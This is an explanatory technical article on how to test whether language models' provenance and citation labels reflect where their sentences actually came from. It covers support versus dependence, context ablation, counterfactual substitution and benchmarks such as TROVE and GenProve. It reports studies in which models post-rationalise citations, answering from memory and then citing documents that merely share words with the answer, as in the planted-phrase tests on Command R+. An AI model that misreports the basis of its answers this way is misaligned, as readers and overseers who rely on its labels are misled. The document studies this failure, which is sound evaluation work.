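# Checking language models' provenance labels with context attribution and ablation

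## What a provenance label says and what could check it

A provenance label is a mark that a language model attaches to a sentence in its answer to show where the sentence came from. It usually identifies the sentence as a quotation from a source, a summary of one, or an inference from one or more. Most labels also point to a passage, and some to the exact sentence within it. Labels are useful when people must check an answer before acting on it, as in legal drafting or medicine, because a quotation takes seconds to verify and an inference can take much longer.

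The model assigns provenance labels itself. It writes "quoted" as it writes any other word, as a likely continuation of the text so far, and nothing ensures that the label matches how the sentence was produced. Someone outside the model can check the label, for example by searching the source for the sentence, or by deleting the cited passage and seeing whether the model still writes the same thing. A label can pass one of these checks and fail the other, because the first tests whether the sentence appears in the source and the second whether the model relied on the passage.

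In an invented example, a user asks when a bridge opened and how long it was in use, and the model receives three passages. Passage A gives the opening year as 1932, passage B gives the closing year as 2007, and passage C, from another publication, repeats the 1932 date. The model answers, "The bridge opened in 1932. It was in use for 75 years." It labels the first sentence as quoted from A and the second as inferred from A and B. Both labels seem right, but whether they are depends on how one interprets them.

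### How a model answers from supplied passages

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities: the probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j, where z stands for the logit. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A whole sentence has a probability too, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with everything before it in view. Researchers nearly always work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

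log p(sentence | context) = Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | context, earlier tokens)

A sentence of six tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of 0.53 and a log-probability of −0.63 (natural logarithm). If deleting a passage cuts the probability of just one of those tokens, say the year, from 0.9 to 0.09, the sentence's log-probability drops by 2.3. Many provenance checks measure such drops. Statisticians also use "logit" for log(p/(1 − p)), a rescaling of a single probability, and both uses occur in the attribution literature.

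The context is the text that the model receives along with the question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the context before the model writes. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and found that RAG was the most common approach. It also notes that standard RAG produces no references, so designers have to add them. Most of these references are coarse. The cited unit was a whole document in 43% of the papers, a paragraph in 40% and a single sentence in 12%. Only 13% of the papers dealt with quoting. A label that names one source sentence and how the model used it is therefore still unusual.

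A model can also answer without any passage. Training stores many facts in its parameters, the numerical weights that define it, and researchers call this store parametric memory. When a fact is in both the passages and parametric memory, it could have come from either, and the finished sentence looks the same. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to cite the document for whatever it took from the document, to answer from its own knowledge without a citation when the document is irrelevant, and never to cite information that it did not get from the document. The sample question is about the capital of Uganda, which the document gives as Kampala. A model of any size will have seen that fact in training. To follow the instruction exactly, it would have to tell whether "Kampala" came from the document or from parametric memory, and there is no obvious reason to think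 it can.

Checks usually return a score rather than a verdict, and the standard way to grade the scores is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose a detector scores sentences by how likely they are to have come from memory. Its AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen sentence from memory scores higher than a randomly chosen sentence that is not from memory. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. AUROC does not depend on how rare sentences from memory are, so when they are rare, a detector with a fairly high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.

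### Labels for finished text

Typed labels were first used to describe finished text. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) places answers on a scale according to how their sentences relate to the quotations they cite. In a quoted answer, every cited quotation appears word for word in the sentence. In a paraphrased answer, the sentence and its quotations imply each other. In an entailed answer, the quotations imply the sentence but not the reverse, because the writer has dropped details or contracted steps of reasoning. An abstractive answer may contain claims with no citation at all. As answers became more abstractive, human raters found them up to 200% more useful, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half and checking took up to three times as long.

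*TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) turned the classification into a benchmark. Given a finished text and its source documents, a system has to find the source sentences behind each sentence of the text and label each link as quotation, compression, inference or "others", a small class for cases such as negation. To build the reference answers, the team ran three search methods over the documents and kept the sentences that at least two of them returned. The team then used GPT-4o to propose links and relations, and eight graduate students corrected the proposals and added sources that GPT-4o had missed. The benchmark covers 5,199 sentences in English and Chinese.

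Annotators do not agree very well on the relations. On a sample that several annotators labelled, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when annotators never differ, was 0.60–0.74 for finding the sources but only 0.49–0.62 for naming the relation. Inconsistent definitions may be part of the reason. The task description in *TROVE* includes paraphrase under compression, while the annotators' manual includes it under quotation. A sentence that shares almost no words with its source could therefore be labelled "quotation" and count as correct.

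Models did worse than people. The best of the 11 that Zhu and colleagues tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro with a search step added before it, had an F1 score of about 65 out of 100 for finding source sentences and about 39 for the relations. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a system's links that are right, and recall, the share of the right links that it finds. Of 672 true inference links, GPT-4o classed 311 as compression and 299 as inference. Newer models would presumably do better, but the boundary between compression and inference is blurred for human readers too, and a stronger model does not make it clearer.

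The target texts in *TROVE* come from existing datasets for summarisation and question answering, so the benchmark contains no hallucinated sentences, and its labels describe a relation between two texts.

### GenProve: labels written along with the answer

In *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model labels its sentences as it writes them. It ends each factual sentence with a tag containing one or more triples, each made up of a document number, a sentence number and a relation, which is Quotation, Compression or Inference. *GenProve* takes these three relations from *TROVE* but drops "others". In the bridge example, the tag after the first sentence might read (A, 1, Quotation), and the tag after the second (A, 1, Inference), (B, 1, Inference).

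To train such a model, the team built ReFInE, a dataset of answers with tags already in place. They started from a public collection of questions, source documents and long reference answers. GPT-4o went through the reference answers sentence by sentence and proposed triples. Three annotators removed or repaired malformed items, and three experts then checked whether the cited sentences fully support each remaining sentence and whether the relation is the right one. ReFInE has 12,540 instances for supervised training, 5,256 for reinforcement learning and 4,838 for evaluation. Quotation is the most frequent relation in all three parts. Because the answers were written before they were labelled, GPT-4o and the experts judged sentences without having observed how they were written. The model therefore learns to produce, as it writes, the labels that a careful reader would have added afterwards.

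Training has two stages. In the first, an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, learns to imitate the tagged reference answers. The second uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to the same question and makes the better-scoring ones more probable. The reward is a weighted sum of two parts:

R = α · R_sim + β · R_prov

For R_sim, a program pairs each generated sentence with the most similar sentence of the reference answer and measures their overlap in wording with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. For R_prov, the program pairs each reference sentence with the most similar generated sentence and computes F1 between their sets of triples. Pairs that are too dissimilar score zero in both. A triple counts only if document, sentence and relation all match. If the annotators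 listed A and C as quotation sources for the opening year and the model listed only A, precision would be 1, recall one half and F1 two thirds. If the model cited only A and called the relation Compression, F1 would be zero, even though A is a correct source.

Neither part of the reward depends on whether the model used the sentence it cites. An answer the model recalled from training earns the full reward if its wording and triples match the reference.

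Wei and colleagues compared GenProve on the evaluation set with 14 other models, which received the same instructions and one worked example. GenProve reached an F1 of 51.2 on the triples, followed by GLM-4.5 with 44.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 42.9. Qwen3-8B without the extra training reached 32.5, and GPT-5 reached 17.9. The comparison somewhat favours GenProve, because only it had trained on thousands of examples labelled to the same conventions. The imitation stage alone gave an F1 of 50.5, which accounts for nearly all of GenProve's gain. When the team scored only the choice of document, GenProve's F1 rose to 92.4, so it evidently finds the right document most of the time and loses points on the exact sentence and the relation.

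The team also had a language model and three human experts grade the labels of each type from 0 to 5. The experts graded a sample of 200 instances. Each cell below gives the language model's score first and the experts' second.

| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 4.43 / 4.16 | 2.45 / 2.57 | 1.40 / 1.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.33 / 3.95 | 1.09 / 1.28 | 0.19 / 0.16 |
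| GLM-4.5 | 4.13 / 3.59 | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.79 / 0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 2.39 / 3.22 | 1.97 / 2.33 | 0.29 / 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.42 / 3.36 | 0.66 / 0.82 | 0.47 / 1.26 |

Inference scores are far lower than quotation scores everywhere, and no model except GenProve scored above 1.3 on inference with either kind of grader. Wei and colleagues attribute this to a gap in reasoning, which may be part of the explanation, but the grading rules also exaggerate the difference. If the reference contains an inference link and the answer has none, the inference score is zero, even if the model cited the right sentences and labelled the relation as compression. GPT-4o was prone to exactly this confusion in *TROVE*. A low score therefore mixes failures to find the evidence with disagreements about how to label the relation.

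The experiments show that a model can learn to predict how annotators would describe the relation between an answer and its sources. They do not show that models can learn to "transparently document their evidence usage", as the paper concludes, and this larger limit would remain even if the scores improved. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) explains that whether a source corroborates a statement does not depend on which model produced the statement. The same is true of the labels in ReFInE. If a person had typed "The bridge opened in 1932" from memory, without seeing any of the passages, an annotator following the guidelines would still have correctly marked it as a quotation of A. Because the label would be correct however the sentence was produced, it gives no information about what caused the sentence.

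### Four claims inside one label

A reader who sees the label "quoted from A" beside "The bridge opened in 1932" will probably take it to mean several things. One of them can be true while another is false, so each needs a separate check.

The narrowest claim is that the words occur in the source. A program can check this by string matching, searching passage A for the sentence or the quoted span. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin produced their quoted answers by having a model write with quotations and then locating each quotation in the sources by exact match. The check takes little compute and needs no access to the model. However, very short strings can match by accident. In *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026), a search for "1982" matched "1982-83". And if the guidelines count close paraphrase as quotation, as those for *TROVE* do, exact matching will reject labels that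 the annotators accept.

The next claim, support, is that passage A, read on its own, implies the sentence. People test this by asking whether they could honestly say "According to A, the bridge opened in 1932". Programs use entailment models, which take two texts and estimate whether the second follows from the first. Support is the only one of the four claims that all three labels share, but for an inferred sentence the program must be given the right passages together. "It was in use for 75 years" follows from A and B jointly and from neither alone, so an entailment model that reads one passage at a time will probably reject this valid inference.

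Dependence is the further claim that the model would have written something else, or been less likely to write the same thing, had the passage been different or absent. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) uses this to distinguish correct citations, which name a document that supports the statement, from faithful ones, which name a document that also had a causal effect on it. Comparing the two texts cannot establish dependence, so testing it requires changing the context and rerunning the model. The simplest method is context ablation, which removes a passage and measures how far the probability of the original sentence falls. The result needs careful interpretation because, with passage A removed, the model can still get 1932 from passage C, and the probability may hardly fall even if the model had been using A.

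A sentence can also depend on a passage that does not support it. Suppose the bridge is well known, its date is in the model's parametric memory, and a fourth passage names the bridge without giving a year. That passage might still make "1932" more probable by making clear which bridge the user means.

The last claim is about origin, that the fact came from the passages and not from parametric memory. The most direct check is counterfactual substitution. An experimenter replaces 1932 with a false year, such as 1951, in both A and C, and asks the question again. A model that now answers 1951 took the date from the context, and one that still answers 1932 took it from memory. Removing the passages separates the two cases less well, because a model with the date in memory may still answer 1932 without the passages even if it used them when they were present. Abbas and colleagues used substitution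 to sort claims by origin, then tried to reproduce the sorting with an entailment model. The entailment model's AUROC was indistinguishable from 0.5 on all six language models they tested. At least on their data, then, passing a support check is no evidence of origin. Post-rationalised citations, which cite passages that agree with an answer the model already had, pass the check too.

The claims a label implies also depend on its type. "Quoted" implies all four, while "condensed" implies all but the first, since the words are supposed to differ. String matching cannot find a source for "It was in use for 75 years", labelled as inferred, because the number 75 occurs in none of the passages. The claim about origin has two parts here. The model may have taken the years 1932 and 2007 from the context, but it must have done the subtraction itself, unless it had learned the figure of 75 years in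 training and did no subtraction. Changing the closing year in B to 2010 would help distinguish calculation from recall, since a model that calculates the figure from the passages should then answer 78.

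## Why a supporting passage need not be the cause of a sentence

Support and dependence both relate a sentence to a passage, and they often occur together, so they are easily confused. Worledge and colleagues formally defined support as corroborative attribution and dependence as contributive attribution. Both definitions start with a stretch of the answer that needs a source. A corroborative evaluator returns 1 if a given source corroborates the stretch and 0 otherwise. Corroboration can mean an exact match, a paraphrase with the same truth conditions, or entailment. A contributive evaluator returns a number between 0 and 1 for how important the source was to a particular model, based on a comparison with a counterfactual model that never had the source.

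Worledge and colleagues applied the contributive definition only to training data, so the counterfactual model must be trained without the source, which takes a great deal of compute. *ContextCite* (2024), which introduced a method for scoring the sources in a context, applies the distinction to passages supplied with the question. The comparison then takes much less compute because context ablation needs no retraining.

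The comparison can use either the model's loss, which here is the negative log-probability of the original answer, or the meaning of the model's new answer. Worledge and colleagues illustrate the second measure with a model that gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. If the model answers "at least 3,000 kilometers" without some source, that source was contributive, because the new answer no longer implies the old one. If it answers "3,475,000 meters", the source was not contributive, because the meaning is the same. The two measures can disagree. Suppose deleting passage A in the bridge example lowers the probability of "1932" from 0.9 to 0.6. The loss rises by 0.41, so A contributed by the first measure. But the model will most likely still write 1932, in which case A did not contribute by the second measure.

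### Each relation without the other

When a fact is well known, a passage can support a model's answer even if the answer doesn't depend on it. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The search component returns a document stating that the capital is Berlin, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The document supports the answer, but the model would have given the same answer without it.

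*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) calls this masking, because knowledge in the model's weights can hide a passage's observable effect. It therefore treats an attribution score as a property of the context and the model together. The Berlin document would presumably score high with a small model that had never learned the capital and close to zero with a large one that had.

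When a model misreads a passage, it can write a sentence that depends on the passage but is not supported by it. Suppose the bridge example had another passage, "The bridge replaced a ferry that closed in 1929", and the model wrote, "The bridge opened in 1929." If the passage were deleted, the model would no longer give that year, so the passage caused the sentence without implying it. An entailment check would correctly reject the sentence but would not show where 1929 came from. *ContextCite* points out that a contributive method would identify the misinterpreted fact.

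### The definition of a faithful citation

Wallat, Heuss, de Rijke and Anand combine the two relations in their definition of citation faithfulness. A citation is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- the cited document is among those that the system retrieved as context;
- the document supports the claim;
- the document had a causal effect on the claim.

In the 2024 preprint, the last two conditions applied to the "statement", the words to which the citation is attached. The published conference version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), applies them to the underlying claim. The change matters because these words are often a fragment. In an answer about penguins, the statement might be "tallest", while the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. Many documents contain the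 word "tallest" without supporting that claim.

The definition requires support, so a citation to the misread ferry passage would not be faithful, even though it would accurately report where the sentence came from. This does not quite match the same paper's informal description of faithfulness as accurately representing how the model derived its answer. For auditing labels, it seems better to score support and dependence separately, because the two failures need different fixes.

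Because the definition does not supply a test, Wallat and colleagues add two necessary conditions that are closer to being measurable. First, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either write something different or reach the same statement another way, for instance from another document or from memory. Second, adding irrelevant documents should not change the citations if the answer stays the same.

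It is hard to show from a model's output alone that it violates the first condition. If an experimenter changes 1932 to 1951 in passage A and the model still answers 1932, the model may have ignored A all along, or it may have used A before the change and C afterward, which the condition allows. Wallat and colleagues concluded that testing the first condition would require a deeper understanding of the model's internal decisions than current techniques offer, and they tested only the second.

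Researchers have looked in particular for a kind of unfaithful citation they call post-rationalisation. The model produces an answer from parametric memory, without regard to the documents, and then looks for a document to cite, perhaps only by matching words. The cited document may happen to support the answer. But if the answer names Berlin as a capital, the model might instead cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin", even though it doesn't mention capitals.

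A generate-then-retrieve system writes the answer first and searches for evidence afterwards, so the evidence cannot have influenced the answer. Other systems give the model documents but then find the citations with a separate search. Citations can reflect what the model used only if the model writes them itself with the documents in view, and even then nothing guarantees that they do. GenProve's model writes its own tags this way, but each tag follows the sentence it describes, so the sentence is already fixed when the model chooses the label.

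### Planted phrases in Command R+

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically to answer from retrieved documents. They used 1,444 real user questions from the Natural Questions dataset, all answerable from Wikipedia pages. For each question, a search component returned 30 short passages, a second model reranked them, and Command R+ received the top five. Following Cohere's template, it then predicted which documents were relevant and which to cite, wrote an answer without citations, and wrote the answer again with citations.

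The citations already looked loosely connected to the earlier steps. In 820 cases, Command R+ cited every document it had selected for citing. In 522 it cited only some of them, and in 12 it cited at least one it had not selected. In the remaining 76, it declined to answer and cited nothing. The median cited span was four tokens long.

The team then took a cited phrase from each answer and appended it to a document unrelated to the claim. One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, and Command R+ had answered "Carl Weathers", citing documents 1 and 2. The team provided a sixth document, about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and added "Carl Weathers" to the end of its unfinished last sentence. When Command R+ answered again, it cited documents 1 and 2 and the one about Nixon.

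The team planted phrases in three kinds of document: random ones, ones that Command R+ had judged relevant but not cited, and ones that it had cited for some other statement. They added the random documents to the original five, and replaced each document of the other two kinds with its altered version. Because any change to the input can change the answer, they counted only the runs in which the original phrase reappeared.

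| Planted document | Runs | Phrase reappeared | Planted document cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 (70%) | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 (68%) | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for something else | 829 | 525 (63%) | 290 (55%) |

The percentages in the last column count only runs in which the phrase reappeared. A document that merely contains "Carl Weathers" gives no reason to think that he played Apollo Creed, so Wallat and colleagues take these citations as signs of post-rationalisation, which they conjecture is common.

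The claim in the 2025 version's abstract that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness" is easy to misread. The 57% is a share of 476 runs in which a document on a related topic had been altered to contain the exact words of the answer. Ordinary retrieved documents rarely look like that. Estimating the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful would require testing the citations that Command R+ produces on unaltered documents for dependence, which this experiment did not do. That share could be higher or lower than 57%. A model that answered from memory and then carefully picked a document that supports the answer would never cite the altered documents, so it would pass the test even though all its citations were unfaithful.

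A document about the *Rocky* films with "Carl Weathers" added at the end comes much closer to stating the claim than Nixon's speech does. Some of the citations in the second and third rows may therefore be reasonable readings of a badly written document, which could explain part of the gap between 12% and 57%. The 2025 version adds a control for this. For the runs in which Command R+ had cited a planted document, the team gave the model that document alone and checked whether it still produced the phrase. It did so in 18 of the 116 random cases, 57 of the 273 relevant ones and 40 of the 290 in the last group, or 14–21%. When given all the documents it had originally cited, it produced the phrase in 35, 111 and 115 cases, or 30–41%. Wallat and colleagues had expected a rate near zero for the planted documents and a higher one for the cited documents. They still conclude, reasonably, that most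 of the planted documents do not contain the claim.

The control gives weaker support to the other half of the interpretation, that the answer came from memory. If Command R+ had memorized who played Apollo Creed, we might expect it to name the actor even when given only Nixon's speech, but it mostly did not. Its training to answer from documents may have made it decline. But the model may instead have taken the name from documents 1 and 2, cited both faithfully, and then added the Nixon document because the name also appeared there. In that case, only the Nixon citation would be wrong.

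The test also assumes, as Wallat and colleagues acknowledge, that inserting an irrelevant document does not change what the model attends to or bases its answer on. Checking this requires evidence from inside the model, such as results from activation patching, which copies internal states from one run into another. The experiment does show, for one model and one dataset, that the presence of the right words in a document strongly affects whether the model cites it. A provenance label produced in the same way could point to a passage because it shares a phrase with the sentence.

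### Swapping the authority behind a legal verdict

In law, the authority that a decision names is supposed to be a reason for the decision. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether the decisions of seven open-weight models would change with a different authority. Five were general-purpose models with 8 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The others were Llama-3.3-70B, which they ran on two of the four datasets, and an approximate reproduction of Legal-Δ-14B, a model trained for legal reasoning. They prompted each model to reason step by step, name the authority it relied on, and finish with a verdict.

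Sadhu and colleagues kept the facts of each case fixed and swapped what they loosely call the authority, which varies with the dataset. In the European Court of Human Rights (ECHR) cases, they asked whether the facts violated Article 8 of the Convention, on private and family life, and then whether the same facts violated Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. For US Supreme Court (SCOTUS) opinions, they swapped the area of law the opinion might belong to. In ContractNLI, a set of non-disclosure agreements, they swapped the obligation the contract might contain. In CaseHOLD, the model reads an excerpt from a US court decision and picks the matching legal holding from five candidates. Here they changed only the name of the cited precedent, to "Doe v. Roe".

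Each model received 30 cases per comparison. The table shows how often the verdict changed, as a range across models, for all cases and for those where the correct verdict differs between the two authorities.

| Dataset | Verdict changed, all cases | Verdict changed, correct verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|
| ECHR | 31–59% | 21–53% |
| SCOTUS | 30–77% | 33–67% |
| ContractNLI | 43–50% | 50–67% |
| CaseHOLD | 0–22% | not applicable |

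The models named the correct authority in 67–100% of their answers. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor indicator that a model depended on it.

The first column of percentages cannot carry this conclusion alone. The same facts may violate both articles or neither, and then a model that applied each article perfectly would give the same verdict twice. The second column avoids the problem, since a model that always answered correctly would score 100%. But a model can fall short of 100% by making ordinary legal mistakes. If its accuracy is a on each question and its errors are independent, its verdict changes with probability

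a² + (1 − a)²

because it must be right both times or wrong both times. Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 77% on ContractNLI, which gives an expected rate of 64%. Its verdict changed in 67% of the 12 cases where it should have, so the result gives no sign that it disregarded the obligation. On ECHR the same model was right 89% of the time, which gives 80%, and its verdict changed in only 48%. That looks like real insensitivity, although the cases in the subset may be harder than the rest and the samples are small. Tossing a coin for each verdict would give 50%.

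Some of the changes are also noise. On ECHR, rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 14–23% of verdicts. Substituting a placeholder authority with no legal standing altered 10–52%, and for both Qwen models it altered more than the real swap did. Sadhu and colleagues also point out that in every dataset except CaseHOLD, the swap changes both the authority named and the question the model has to answer.

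CaseHOLD isolates the name, and the verdict hardly changed there. For Qwen3-8B, it did not change in any of the 18 usable cases. Sadhu and colleagues interpret this result cautiously too, because the rest of the excerpt may be enough to identify the holding. A citation can be redundant even if the model used it, just as passage A is redundant when C repeats the date.

The team also tracked when each model settled on its verdict, by decoding its internal state at the end of every sentence. If a model were post-rationalising, its verdict would be expected to form before the authority appeared. The team never observed this order on any ECHR or SCOTUS pair. However, the prompt required an authority, and the models usually restated it in their first sentence, so a verdict had almost no chance to form earlier. The audit is therefore evidence that a named authority often makes little difference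 to the verdict, but rather weak evidence about how the authority came to be named. It also differs from a test of provenance labels, which point to a passage in the context, because most of these authorities were part of the question.

### Whether readers need dependence as well as support

Wallat and colleagues argue that correct citations are not enough, and that users need some assurance that the model actually used the documents it cites. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

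1. Readers trust a cited sentence partly because they trust the source.
2. That trust is justified only if the sentence came from the source.
3. A source can support a sentence that did not come from it.
4. Readers cannot tell from the text whether this has happened.

If all four are true, a reader needs evidence of dependence in addition to evidence of support.

The Berlin example is enough to establish the third premise. The fourth is nearly as secure, because faithful and post-rationalised citations can be identical word for word, and Abbas and colleagues found that entailment models also could not separate claims by origin. The first is an empirical claim about readers. Wallat and colleagues cite early evidence that misleading explanations can increase trust, but note that nobody has yet properly tested the effect of misleading citations.

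Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. People often remember a fact and then look up a reference to cite in a footnote, and no one thinks this makes the footnote defective. If passage A says that a bridge opened in 1932 and A is reliable, then the bridge very probably opened in 1932, however the model arrived at its sentence. A reader who finds the date in A has what they need. Worledge and colleagues take much the same view, listing question answering and fact-checking as applications that require only corroborative attribution. They add that one corroborating source is enough to accept a statement if the sources are up to date, trustworthy and free of contradictions.

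I think this objection succeeds for the case it describes.

The second premise is false as stated for a reader who opens the passage. But this depends heavily on the sources not contradicting each other, because a model that already has its answer may choose the passage that agrees with it.

A correct citation is much weaker evidence for an answer if the model searched for a passage that agrees with it. Suppose, for illustration, that an answer is false and each of five passages has a 10% chance of wrongly agreeing with it, independently of the others. A passage chosen in advance agrees 10% of the time, but a model that searches all five will find at least one that agrees 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The reader sees a correct citation in either case. Evidence that the answer depended on the cited passage helps, but a model can also rely on one passage and disregard another that contradicts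 it. Reading the other four passages would be a better remedy, if the reader has time.

Many readers will not open the cited passage. They rely on the label being right in general, so it matters to them whether the citations would stay right in new cases. Suppose a company's assistant answers a question about refunds from memory and cites the refund policy, which agrees, so every support check passes. The company then shortens the refund period from 30 days to 14, but the assistant keeps answering "30 days" and citing the policy. Anyone who opens the document can now see the error, and running an entailment model on the new answers would also detect it. But only a test of whether the answer depended on the policy could have revealed the problem before the policy changed.

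Dependence also matters to people repairing a system. Worledge and colleagues observe that corroborative methods offer little help in correcting a model after someone finds a false statement, and they list debugging among the tasks that need both kinds of attribution. In the ferry example, a developer who knows which passage produced "1929" can reword it or split it up. Dependence matters in legal verdicts for a different reason, because a litigant is owed the actual grounds of the decision. A statute that played no part in the verdict is not one of those grounds, even if it would have justified the same result.

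For everyday question answering, then, the objection may be a better reason to change the label than to skip the dependence test. "Supported by A" means only what an entailment check can confirm, while "quoted from A" and "condensed from A" also describe how the sentence arose. Wallat and colleagues instead propose that a model answering from memory should leave out the citation or name "model memory" as its source. That would tell readers more, but the model would again be reporting on its own workings, and someone would have to check that label too.

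## Removing passages and measuring the change

Context ablation is the most direct test of dependence. An experimenter carries it out in four steps:

1. The model answers the question with the full context, and the experimenter keeps the answer exactly as written.
2. The experimenter feeds back the question, the context and everything the model wrote before the chosen sentence, and reads off the log-probability of that sentence.
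3. The experimenter deletes a passage, changes nothing else, and repeats step 2.
4. The first log-probability minus the second is the passage's score.

In symbols, let C be the full set of passages and S whichever passages are left in the context. Then

ℓ(S) = log p(sentence | question, S, answer so far)

and the score of passage A is ℓ(C) − ℓ(C without A). A score of 0.69 means that deleting the passage halved the sentence's probability. The score is negative if the sentence became more probable, as it might if the deleted passage gave a different year. As a rough threshold, *ContextCite* counts a source as relevant when deleting it changes the probability by a factor of at least two.

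In steps 2 and 3, the model only processes existing text, so it can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in a single forward pass, whereas writing an answer takes one pass per token. A forward pass is one run of the input through the network.

### Keeping the answer fixed or writing it again

The experimenter could instead delete the passage and have the model generate a new answer. This is closer to what a user would see, and it works with any system that returns text, even one that doesn't report probabilities. But the new answer will often be worded differently, so someone has to judge whether its meaning has changed. If the system samples its tokens, answers can differ even when nothing has been deleted. Small effects are also harder to detect this way. Scoring a fixed answer measures the earlier fall from 0.9 to 0.6 in the probability of "1932" in two passes, while regeneration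 would need dozens of answers to estimate it.

Scoring a fixed answer also has a weakness, because the answer's probability depends on its wording as well as on the fact it states. Deleting a passage might make the model prefer "It opened in 1932" to "The bridge opened in 1932". The score would then be positive even though the model would still give the same date. Measuring the change at each token helps to separate the fact from the wording. In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model how many wings a mosquito has and gave it a passage that mentioned "a pair of wings". The model answered, "A mosquito has two wings." When they removed the sentence about the wings, the model's predictions changed most at the word "two", which is where a dependence on the fact should appear.

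Earlier words in the answer can also reveal the fact. After "Amos", the rest of "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre" may be easier to predict without the passage. An earlier sentence can also make a later one easier to predict, which matters most for inferred sentences.

If a model adds a provenance label to each sentence, as GenProve does, the labels on earlier sentences are part of the answer so far. After the experimenter deletes passage A, some of those labels point to a passage that no longer exists, which may itself disturb the model's predictions. Stripping the labels before scoring is probably safest.

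### Ways to take a passage out

The experiments in *ContextCite* delete the passage's tokens and close the gap, which can change the meaning of the remaining text. In the paper's example, "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco," deleting the middle sentence makes "He" refer to John. This removes a fact about Charlie and adds a false claim about John, and the score reflects both changes. Document titles also need a rule. For one dataset of short titled documents, the experiments kept a title as long as at least one sentence of its document remained.

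A placeholder such as "[text removed]" would show the model that something is missing, which might make it less likely to read "He" as John. However, the placeholder is itself unusual text, and a model might respond to it by hedging or declining to answer.

The third option is masking, which leaves the text in place but blocks the model's attention to it. Attention is the mechanism by which a model reads earlier tokens while processing later ones. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) blocks attention to the masked tokens in every layer, so nothing from them can reach the answer. The remaining text keeps its position, but the problem with "He" remains because the model cannot read Charlie's name.

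None of these methods produces the document its author would have written without the fact. The problem is probably worse when removing sentences than when removing whole passages, since passages from different publications rarely refer to each other.

### Leave-one-out, necessity and sufficiency

Leave-one-out applies the procedure to every source in turn, always restoring the last one before removing the next. With n sources it takes n + 1 forward passes, one of them for the full context. Its scores measure necessity, how far the sentence's probability falls without the source. The same formula works for a group of sources S:

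necessity(S) = ℓ(C) − ℓ(C without S)

Sufficiency is how well the probability holds up when S is all that remains. It is convenient to measure the shortfall, which is close to zero if S is sufficient:

shortfall(S) = ℓ(C) − ℓ(S)

ContextCite's attribution scores rest on necessity and sufficiency, as Li and colleagues explain, and SelfCite, a method for training models to cite, rewards both.

Removing the whole context is the extreme case of a necessity test. The difference ℓ(C) − ℓ(nothing) is the amount that all the passages together added to the sentence's log-probability. Sufficiency is hard to interpret without this figure. If the model already knows when the bridge opened, the sentence is probable with no passages at all, and then even a passage about the weather is "sufficient". It is therefore better to measure what a source adds to an empty context:

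gain(S) = ℓ(S) − ℓ(nothing)

The shortfall and the gain always add up to the effect of the whole context, so a sufficient source is interesting only when that effect is large.

### Two passages with the same date

Leave-one-out goes wrong when two passages state the same fact, as A and C do in the bridge example. Suppose that the model does not know the bridge from training and that either A or C is enough for it to answer confidently. To put numbers on this, let the logit of "The bridge opened in 1932", here log(p/(1 − p)) for the sentence as a whole, be 4 if A or C remains and −4 if both are gone. Converting back with p = 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) gives these probabilities:

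| Passages left | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 4 | 0.98 |
| B and C | 4 | 0.98 |
| A and C | 4 | 0.98 |
| A and B | 4 | 0.98 |
| A alone | 4 | 0.98 |
| C alone | 4 | 0.98 |
| B alone | −4 | 0.02 |
| None | −4 | 0.02 |

Deleting any one passage changes nothing, so A, B and C all have a leave-one-out score of 0, even though A gives the date and B does not. The sentence depends entirely on the context, since deleting A and C together lowers its probability from 0.98 to 0.02, a fall of 4.0 in log-probability. Sufficiency gives a more sensible result here, with a gain of 4.0 for both A and C and 0 for B.

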